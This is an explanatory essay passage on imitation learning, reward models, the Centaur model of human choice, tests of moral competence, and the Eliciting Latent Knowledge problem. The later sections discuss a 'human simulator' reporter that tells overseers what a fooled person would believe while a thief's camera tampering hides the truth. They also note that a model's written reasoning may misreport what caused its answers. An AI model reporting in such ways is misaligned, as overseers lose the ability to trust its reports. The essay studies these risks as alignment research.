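Later researchers have looked for remedies that need less trial and error. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) targets learners that repeat the expert's previous action, using a method that doesn't require running the learner during training. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) varies the starting situation to identify confusing inputs, then hides them. *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where human experts looked. As with evaluators, though, looking at something doesn't prove that it influenced the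 decision.

Preference data can cause the same confusion. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes a study of three robot tasks in which learned rewards depended on the wrong causes even after many comparisons.

### Information that only the expert has

The learner in the brake-light example has too much information, but a learner can also have too little. Suppose a delivery driver takes a detour whenever the radio reports that a bridge is closed, which happens on 20% of days. The recordings contain only the view through the windscreen. A learner that copies the driver's choices perfectly, given what it sees, takes the detour at random on 20% of days. It chooses correctly on 68% of days (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), while a system that never took the detour would be right on 80%.

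In longer tasks, the learner may also mistake its own earlier actions for evidence. In the recordings, a driver who had turned towards the detour always knew that the bridge was closed. A learner that makes the same turn at random will carry on as if the bridge were closed. In 2021, Pedro Ortega and colleagues at DeepMind called such errors "auto-suggestive delusions". A chatbot trained on well-informed people's answers could make the same kind of error by guessing at a fact and then relying on the guess.

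Imitation can still succeed if the learner sees something that reveals the hidden information, such as other cars turning back from the bridge. It can also succeed if the information affects what the expert does but not how well it turns out. In 2020 Junzhe Zhang, Daniel Kumor and Elias Bareinboim worked out when a learner can match an expert's performance despite hidden information, given a known diagram of causes and effects. Such results guarantee performance, but the learner may still not share the expert's reasons. For example, a learner that watches the other cars makes the same decisions as the driver without having the driver's reason, and does equally well as long as those cars are well informed.

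### Copying stronger language models

Developers often train language models on the answers of stronger ones. In 2023 Arnav Gudibande and colleagues trained models of up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. Crowd workers rated about 70% of these models' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But the models improved little on tests of factual knowledge and problem solving, except on tasks that the training answers covered well. They had copied ChatGPT's confident, orderly style but not most of its ability.

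A finished answer doesn't show the steps that led to it, so a learner trained only on answers lacks information the expert used. Newer training data often include the steps. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them with full written reasoning from its R1 model. In this case copying clearly transferred ability. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6% of the problems in a mathematics competition after this training, while the same starting model solved 47.0% after reinforcement learning instead.

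It is less clear whether it transferred R1's reasons. Later that year, Dacheng Li and colleagues found that training on reasoning with wrong final answers lowered accuracy by only 3.2% compared with training on correct reasoning, while shuffling or deleting steps lowered it much more. The learners seem to have copied a way of working, such as trying an approach and then checking it, and drawn most of the content from their earlier training. A stronger model's written reasoning may also misreport what determined its answer. A learner could then copy the text perfectly without copying the cause of the answer.

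### Centaur

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduced Centaur, a language model trained to predict what people do in psychology experiments. Its training data, Psych-101, cover 160 experiments in which about 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices.

The researchers wrote out each person's session as text, including the instructions, what the person saw, what they chose and what happened next. They started from Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, left its weights unchanged, and added trainable parts amounting to 0.15% of its size. They trained these parts to predict only the human choices, not the surrounding text.

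The table compares Centaur with Llama and with models that psychologists designed for the particular task. The main measure is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the choice the person made, so lower is better. A value of 0.44 corresponds to a typical probability of 64%, and 0.56 to 57%.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Psychologists' model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
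| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three options instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

The second test used magic carpets instead of the spaceships in the training data. In the third, the psychologists' model was a weak baseline. The researchers had fitted it to a task with two options, and with three options it hardly beat guessing, which scores 1.10. The first comparison also favoured Centaur somewhat, because the psychologists' models used one set of parameters for everybody, whereas researchers normally fit such models to each person separately.

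Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur on more than predicting single choices. In a game about exploring two uncertain options, Centaur played whole sessions by itself and scored about as well as people did (54.1 points against 52.8). Its outputs also helped predict people's response times, and its internal activity predicted brain scans better than Llama's did. The authors present Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of cognition and leave the theory itself to future research.

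One of the researchers' own analyses shows why predicting people's choices well doesn't establish how they make them. In an experiment, people picked between two products, each with positive or negative ratings from four experts of differing reliability. The researchers used another AI model, DeepSeek-R1, to generate a possible strategy, in which people count the positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. This rule scored 181.7 and Centaur scored 72.5 on a measure of fit where lower is better.

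The researchers then looked at choices that Centaur predicted correctly and the rule got wrong. In these cases, people had followed a more reliable expert instead of the count. Replacing the strict rule with a weighted average of the two strategies brought the score to 71.7. Using Centaur had helped them find a better and simpler model, but this short formula now predicted the choices as well as Centaur's network of 70 billion parameters did.

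### Shortcuts in people's choices

People tend to repeat or alternate their choices, so a model can partly predict a person's next choice without using the task. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* reports that Centaur beat psychologists' models even when it received no task, and underperformed on other tasks when it received no choice history.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested Centaur on the four tasks where it predicted people best. They removed the instructions, removed everything except the choices, or replaced the instructions with an order to always answer J. Centaur still beat the psychologists' models on all four tasks when the instructions were missing or misleading, and on two when it had only the choices. It did best with the original text, but Liu and Ding conclude that it doesn't truly understand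 instructions.

The misleading instruction is weaker evidence than it seems. The rest of the text still recorded what participants had done, and they had not followed that instruction. A psychologist reading the record would infer that the participant was ignoring the instruction and predict the next choice accordingly. Centaur's task was to predict the participant's choices, so ignoring the instruction was sensible. The test with only the choices is more revealing because Centaur had nothing else to go on.

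A broader study suggests that shortcuts of this kind are only part of the explanation. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained 14 smaller models on Centaur's data. They tested eight of them on 27 experiments, removing information in stages, and measured what remained of the models' advantage over guessing:

R = (ln k − loss after removal) / (ln k − loss with the full text)

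Here k is the number of options and ln k is the loss from guessing. R is 1 if the loss is zero and 0 if the model does no better than guessing.

| Information the model received | R |
|---|---|
| Full text | 1.00 |
| No instructions | 0.84 |
| Vague words such as "a shape" for what people saw, and "some points" for results | −0.12 |
| Choices and a minimal statement of the options | −0.26 |

The models needed information about what people saw and what resulted from their choices, but not most of the instructions. Choice history alone had been enough on sequential tasks that earlier critics examined, but it was not enough on average.

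The negative values call for caution, though. A model that only lacked information could score zero by guessing, but these models did worse, perhaps because the altered text was unlike anything in their training. *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?* (2026) avoids this problem by retraining a model on choices alone. It also fits models to simulated choosers whose rules are known, so researchers can check whether a model reacts to missing information as the chooser would.

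Oh and Gobet also shuffled the order of earlier trials. This barely changed the model's predictions in a task where people judged which of three objects was the odd one out and each trial was independent, but it did change them in a task where each offer depended on the previous answer. This pattern would be expected from a model that had learned the structure of the tasks, although only one task with independent trials was available.

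The models' success only partly carried over to new experiments. On 18 experiments absent from the training data, only three of the 14 models beat a Qwen model that had not been trained on human choices. Oh and Gobet see such models as a way to estimate how predictable people are in familiar kinds of experiment, not as explanations of how people choose.

### Acting alone and human limits

Predicting a person's next choice is easier than behaving like a person, because the model is given the person's actual earlier choices before each prediction. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a game in which one option gives a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%. After 50 rounds, the odds swap. A player who notices and switches once, at round 55 of 100, repeats their previous choice in 98 of the 99 rounds after the first. A model that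 always repeats the last choice would predict all 98 correctly, but if it played the game itself, it would never switch.

Centaur showed a milder version of this problem. It predicted choices in the game better than Llama did, but when it played by itself it adapted weakly to the swap, and in some runs it never switched. Its behaviour resembles that of the learner that waits for the brake light. But the choices it predicted came from a simple simulated learner, so this test didn't measure how well it predicts actual people.

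Namazova and colleagues did use human data for the game about exploration. People explore more in this game when they have more choices left, but Centaur did not reproduce this when it played alone. Binz and colleagues had found human-like exploration in the same kind of game, but they compared total reward and a fitted measure of curiosity, while Namazova and colleagues tracked how often players chose the better option. A model can match people on both of Binz and colleagues' measures and still miss the pattern the game was designed to detect. On a card-sorting test outside its training data, Centaur also kept following old rules far more than people do.

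Other critics looked for abilities that no person has. In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers and colleagues argue that Centaur lacks the basic limits of human cognition and behaves implausibly under simple manipulations. Their tests found that its short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. A language model can refer back to a long list of digits in its input, whereas people forget most of it. This is stronger evidence that Centaur works differently from people than a good score with the instructions removed, because here the difference changes the answers.

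In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) gave other language models information about one of Centaur's main tasks without training them on it, and some fitted people's choices about as well as Centaur did. They report similar results for brain activity. If systems with such different training fit equally well, the fit can't show that Centaur in particular shares people's mechanisms.

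The Centaur team did not respond when Live Science asked about Liu and Ding's findings for its article *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* The tests on new tasks and the unaided runs in the team's original paper already partly address the criticisms. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who took no part in either study, told Live Science that the findings don't refute the general approach but do "shift the burden of proof". Binz and other members of the team later built a dataset 3.5 times as large. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) reports their finding that training a language model to be an assistant makes it worse at predicting people.

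### Whether good prediction requires the right causes

Despite these failures, one could still expect a good enough predictor to represent the causes of people's behaviour. The brake-light rule fails in a car with a broken bulb, so a learner trained on enough such cars would have to stop using it. Each new kind of variation eliminates some shortcuts, and with enough variation, only the real causes still predict what the expert will do.

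Mathematical results support a version of this argument. De Haan and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions, that a learner can correctly predict how the expert will respond to arbitrary changes in the inputs only if it has learned which inputs cause the expert's actions. In a related result from 2024, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment if it does nearly as well as possible under a wide enough range of changes to that environment.

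The required range of changes is hard to achieve. A learner trained on a million hours of driving with working bulbs would still follow the brake-light rule. Oh and Gobet's models improved less with each doubling of the number of participants, while the experiments stayed the same. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur could probably model any data with enough statistical regularity, whether or not they came from people. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur predicted people in economic games with 64% accuracy and artificial players with only 35%. But Centaur had trained on data from people, so this doesn't show that it would have trouble learning to predict the artificial players.

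The proofs also concern only which inputs affect an action. That isn't enough to support a claim about reasoning, because systems that use the same inputs can still take different steps, as Hoffman's two formulas do. Experiments can reveal more by changing the person's state. If tired people rely on fewer cues, a model that predicts them well in every state has to represent something that varies with tiredness, though it might not represent it as people's brains do.

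A learner may also find a good predictor before it finds the right rule because the predictor can be easier to compute. In *Machine Learning for Modeling Human Decisions*, Reichman, Peterson and Griffiths consider someone who accepts an option if it has enough of the features they care about. A car buyer might want at least two of three things, such as an electric motor, white paint and a low price, and ignore everything else. An explanation would give each feature a weight of 1 if the buyer cares about it and 0 if not. Finding such weights from examples is NP-hard, so it is probably intractable for large problems. If the weights can be any numbers, standard methods quickly find some that predict the choices almost perfectly. But these weights may be 0.9, 1.3 and 0.2, which don't show which features the buyer cares about.

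The argument from variety can be tested. Oh and Gobet, who varied only the number of participants, propose training models on different numbers of experiments. If variety stops models from relying on shortcuts, adding new kinds of experiment should improve predictions on unfamiliar experiments much more than adding the same amount of data from familiar ones. Researchers could then remove or change individual cues in the unfamiliar experiments and check whether the model's predictions change as people's choices do.

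## Does a model need to share its evaluators' reasoning?

Reward models and imitation learners can predict people well by methods that people don't use. Whether that is a fault depends on what developers want from the model, and for some purposes the model shouldn't reason like its evaluators.

### The argument from predictive adequacy

A thermometer doesn't detect a fever the way a hand on the forehead does, but that doesn't make it less useful. One can argue the same of a reward model. Developers use it for its judgments, so if those are right wherever they use it, how it reaches them doesn't affect the result. Hoffman took roughly this view of his equations.

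Copying more of how an evaluator judges can even make a model worse, because the model would also copy the evaluator's mistakes from tiredness and the kind of inconsistency that equations fitted to clinicians' judgments left out.

It may also be unclear whose reasoning the model should share. Suppose three evaluators prefer the same answer to a question about tenants' rights. One noticed that the rejected answer cites a repealed law, another found it condescending, and the third thought it was too long. A model could predict their unanimous choice, but no single line of reasoning would match all three. Even one person's stated reasons may differ from the reasons they use. Hoffman calculated that a computer with fitted weights would reproduce Psychologist D's ratings more closely than D could by applying the weights he said he used.

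The weak point of the argument is the phrase "wherever they use it". Hoffman's standard was a model that predicts judgments "for any given set of information", but his judges rated only 100 or 150 profiles of one kind. New situations can separate cues that used to occur together, as when a car slows but its brake light has failed. Optimisation makes this problem worse because it selects answers that the reward model overrates.

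Both objections are about wrong verdicts on cases nobody checked, so they show that shared reasoning can be useful evidence of how a model will judge those cases, not that it is valuable in itself. If a reward model marks an answer down because a date is false, developers have some reason to expect that it will catch a false date in a tidier answer. But shared reasoning leads to correct verdicts only as far as the evaluator's own reasoning does. An evaluator who checks dates against an unreliable encyclopedia will be wrong about some of them, and a model that shares the method will be wrong about the same ones.

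### Whether people are owed relevant reasons

Some decisions seem to require the right reasons as well as the right outcome. Suppose two programs rank the same patients in the same order for organ transplants, one by medical urgency and likely benefit, and the other by postcode, which happens to correlate with both in this region. A patient ranked near the bottom by the second program could reasonably object, even though the first would have ranked them the same.

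A patient could test the objection by asking, "Would I have ranked higher with the same illness and a different address?" Under the postcode program, the answer is yes, so the two programs do give different verdicts, although only in an altered case. If they gave the same ranking for every possible combination of illness and address, a patient's address would never affect the result in either of them, and it is hard to see what complaint about the ranking would remain. On this account, patients are owed a decision that responds to relevant facts and ignores irrelevant ones, whether or not it resembles a doctor's thinking.

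A hospital misleads a patient if it says urgency decided their ranking when their postcode did, even if the ranking was right. Some people may also hold that a decision about a life should come from someone who can take responsibility for it. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), current language models lack moral competence if the term requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others. Improving their verdicts would not meet that requirement.

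### Moral performance and moral competence

A 2026 *Nature* paper by Haas and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and several universities, uses a less demanding definition. According to an article about the paper in UAB Reporter (2026), a University of Alabama at Birmingham publication, moral performance means producing morally appropriate outputs, while moral competence means producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. The terms come from the linguist Noam Chomsky, who distinguished a speaker's knowledge of a language from the use of that knowledge in particular situations.

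Joshua May, a philosopher and co-author of the paper, told UAB Reporter that many people prefer AI's ethical reasoning to human reasoning, even that of the *New York Times* Ethicist column. He thinks researchers have been too quick to conclude from such results that the models have moral expertise. A model's training data may include the standard moral dilemmas and what philosophers wrote about them, so the model could imitate good moral reasoning without being capable of it. Haas and colleagues call this the facsimile problem.

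Haas and colleagues propose testing models on dilemmas that are unlikely to be in the training data, including one in which artificial insemination makes a father his own child's half-brother. They also propose rewording each dilemma and varying its details. When judging a lie to a spouse, for example, a competent model should consider whether the lie was told to plan a surprise party, but ignore whether it was told on a Tuesday. These tests examine answers, as Birnbaum's experiment on prediction did, and a model could pass them without going through a person's steps. Haas and colleagues argue that competence would probably be the best evidence that a model will go on performing well at scale. That gives even someone interested only in verdicts a reason to care about competence.

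Other researchers want to score the reasoning too. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) divide moral competence into five abilities: identifying a case's relevant features, weighting them, connecting them to moral reasons, reaching a coherent judgment, and recognising when information is missing. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar argue that existing tests may not adequately assess the moral reasoning models need.

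Seth Lazar, who worked on both papers, has since criticised some of the pessimism in this field. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) re-examined MoReBench, a test that scores models' discussions of moral dilemmas against lists of considerations written by philosophers. They argue that a discussion can reasonably leave out many considerations, so they asked models to write lists, as the philosophers had. The table shows how much of the philosophers' lists each model covered on 100 dilemmas.

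| Model | In an open discussion | In its own list |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2% | 88.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5% | 86.2% |

Zhu and Lazar also found that 44% of the philosophers' criteria broke MoReBench's rule that criteria should be general. Rewriting those criteria raised the models' scores by an average of 18.4 points. So even reasons written by experts can be a faulty standard.

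The models evidently identify most of what philosophers consider relevant. But Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, covered more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, which suggests that listing considerations is relatively easy. Adding trivial items also doesn't lower a model's coverage score. Zhu and Lazar accept that organising considerations into a sound answer differs from listing them. A model could also list every consideration correctly and then decide on some other basis, as with the written assessments of generative reward models.

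Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, also object to using human reasons as a standard, in their case because people's values legitimately differ. They instead test whether a model's decisions are coherent by anyone's values. In one scenario, an AI agent monitoring a chemical plant detects a leak. It has been told to wait for approval, but the evidence suggests it should act immediately. The researchers wrote the scenario in five wordings at each of five levels of harm and ran each version 100 times. They then checked whether the decision stayed the same across wordings, moved in only one direction as the harm grew, and was consistent from run to run. In a further test, they checked whether the agent avoided options that everyone involved would reject.

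Libert and colleagues tested nine leading models, and none was coherent across all three scenarios. In the worst case, changing only the wording shifted how often a model took an action by 99 percentage points. This is good evidence that something irrelevant was affecting the decision, and it doesn't depend on any theory of how people decide. Passing would prove much less, because an agent that always waited for permission could pass every test, even with a leak about to reach a school. Libert and colleagues accept this limit and describe their conditions as a floor for alignment and not a target.

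### The two reporters in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*

A model can also reason too much like its evaluators, a danger that Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a high-tech vault. One part of the system, the predictor, takes a video of the room and a planned series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system then searches for actions whose predicted video people would approve of.

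Some of those actions may be too complicated for people to follow. One plan might let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. To predict that the camera will keep showing a diamond, the predictor has to represent the picture in its internal activity. The developers therefore add a second part, called the reporter, which reads that activity and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train the reporter on simple cases where people are sure of the answer.

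Two different reporters would do well in this training. The direct translator puts the predictor's information about the diamond into words. The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from watching the video.

| Situation | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe | Yes | Yes |
| A thief visibly takes it | No | No |
| A thief takes it and leaves a picture in front of the camera | No | Yes |

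If the training data contain only the first two situations, the reporters give identical answers and have the same loss. If people make predictable mistakes in the labels, the human simulator matches the labels better than the direct translator, even though it gives wrong answers when people are fooled. For example, if a reflection fools people into mislabelling 20 videos out of 10,000, the human simulator can match all 10,000 labels, while the direct translator matches only 9,980.

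A developer who wanted a model to share its evaluators' reasoning would have to choose the human simulator, because it infers the answer from the video as they do. But the developer needs the direct translator, which reaches its answers in a way that no evaluator could. This is a more extreme version of the case of the robot hand that seemed to grasp a ball.

Christiano and colleagues looked for a solution by proposing training methods and, for each one, trying to describe a possible AI system for which it would fail. One proposal is to have a person operate the vault, tamper with the camera and label the result. The labels are then correct even when other people watching would be fooled, so a reporter that simulates an ordinary viewer does badly. But a reporter could simulate a viewer who checks for every trick a person might think of. It would pass this training and still miss tampering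 based on physics that nobody understands. Using AI assistants to improve people's understanding would make such cases rarer, but the same objection applies to whatever people and their assistants still don't know.

Another approach is to penalise complicated reporters, since simulating a person requires a whole model of human inference, while translation might need only a kind of dictionary. But the size of that human model is fixed, and the dictionary grows more complicated as the predictor's way of representing the world becomes less like ours. For a large enough predictor, simulating a person could be simpler than translating. Penalising reporters that take a long time to compute their answers faces a similar objection, though Christiano and colleagues found it less conclusive.

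These objections rule out a method if it could fail in any plausible case. They don't show that ordinary training would usually produce a human simulator, and Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious which reporter training would find. Christiano put the chance that a solution exists for the worst case at about 50%.

### Proposals and objections since 2021

The Alignment Research Center, which published their report, then held a contest for new methods. It received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes, according to its *ELK prize results*. One winner used the idea that small changes in the world should rarely cause large changes in a reporter's answers. For example, a thief might raise a false screen in front of the camera in one second, then in half a second on the next attempt, and so on until the movement is too fast for the camera to catch. The direct translator answers "no" throughout,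 but the human simulator switches to "yes" as soon as the screen moves too fast to see. The developers could penalise such sudden switches when the predictor's internal activity has barely changed.

The objection is that a small change in the predictor's activity can represent a large change in the world. If the predictor stores information as something like sentences, adding "not" barely changes the text but reverses the meaning. An honest reporter would then also have to change its answer suddenly, and the penalty would wrongly fall on it.

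Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved theorems about the general problem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the most probable answer according to the system's own model of the world. Suppose a weather system must say whether the sun was shining, using only temperature, rain and wind. "Yes" is truthful if the sun was shining and honest if the system's model makes sunshine most likely. An evaluation simulator says "yes" if the evaluator would infer sunshine from the evidence. In suitable environments, a capable enough system is truthful whenever it is honest, but this doesn't ensure that training produces an honest system.

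If evaluators make mistakes in training that a system can learn to predict, every system that does as well as possible under all conditions will simulate the evaluator. Even if evaluators make no mistakes in training, a simulator is still possible if they would make some outside it. No training method based only on a system's behaviour can then guarantee that the system is honest.

The second result is that training may produce a simulator, but it doesn't establish how likely that is. It also assumes a training method that doesn't favour any system over others that are equally capable. Real training methods do favour some systems, as the examples with correlated cues showed, though nobody has established that they favour honest ones. Friedl and colleagues suggest using feedback based on a system's internal workings, which their theorem doesn't rule out.

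Other proposals try to separate the two kinds of answer through the wording of the question. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) describes a system that uses one form of words for facts and another for what someone says. Users could then ask whether the diamond is in the vault without asking what a person would say about it. The paper acknowledges that the problem isn't fully resolved. One remaining difficulty is making sure the system has learned that the factual form means "true" and not "what a careful person would accept".

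*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model on judgments from weaker and stronger oversight, telling it how good the oversight behind each judgment was, and then asking it to answer as an ideal evaluator would. This could work well where better oversight steadily removes errors. But if even the best evaluators in the data share a blind spot, the model couldn't learn to correct it from their judgments.

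### Three targets for a model of judgment

"Matching the evaluator" can mean matching the process that actually produced the evaluator's choice, the reasons the evaluator would endorse after careful thought, or the facts that make an answer good. Suppose an evaluator compares three pieces of code for a website that shows customers their invoices.

- Code A has neat comments but crashes if a customer has no invoices.
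- Code B is short and works, but a customer can see other people's invoices by changing a number in the web address.
- Code C works and keeps invoices private, but it is longer.

At the end of a long shift, the evaluator picks A because its comments make it look careful. If she had an hour to spare, she would run her tests, find that A crashes, and choose B over C because B is shorter. Her tests don't cover B's privacy flaw, and she has never come across one like it. If she knew about it, she would choose C.

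| Target | Code it favours | A use that calls for it |
|---|---|---|
| Her actual process | A | Predicting which bugs tired reviewers will miss |
| Her considered reasons | B | Learning how her team wants to trade brevity against detail |
| The facts that make code good | C | Deciding which code to put on the website |

A company that wants to know whether shorter shifts would reduce errors needs a model that makes the same mistakes as the evaluator. A model that always chose C would be useless for this. Psychologists who study judgment also need a model that reproduces mistakes, and for them a difference in process is a defect if it changes how the model responds to new conditions.

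Considered reasons matter most where people's values or tastes have to settle the question, such as how formal a letter should be or how a charity should divide its budget. The inversion problem is that recorded choices can be a poor guide to these reasons. Methods such as R-Align, which reward a model for matching reference reasons, come closer to teaching considered reasons than training on verdicts does. But they would still teach a model to prefer B if whoever wrote the reference had missed the privacy flaw.

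The evaluator's reasoning matters to the choice of code for the website only as far as it helps her find code that works and keeps data private. A program that detected the flaw by a method she couldn't follow would be better than one that shared her tests. The facts determine which code exposes the invoices, but how much extra length is worth accepting to protect them depends on what she and the customers care about. Developers therefore often need people's considered reasons to determine what makes an answer good, and the facts to determine which answer meets that standard. Similarly, the direct translator reports whether the diamond is there and leaves people to decide what they would give up to keep it.

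Each target also calls for different data. Developers could learn the evaluator's actual process from choices she makes during ordinary work. To learn her considered reasons, they could give her more time, let her run tests and show her objections from colleagues before she chooses again. To train a model on the facts, they could have a security specialist plant privacy flaws in working code and label them, as the human operator labels tampering in the vault. The labels would be right even where the evaluator's choice was wrong, but they would cover only the kinds of flaw that a specialist knows how to plant.
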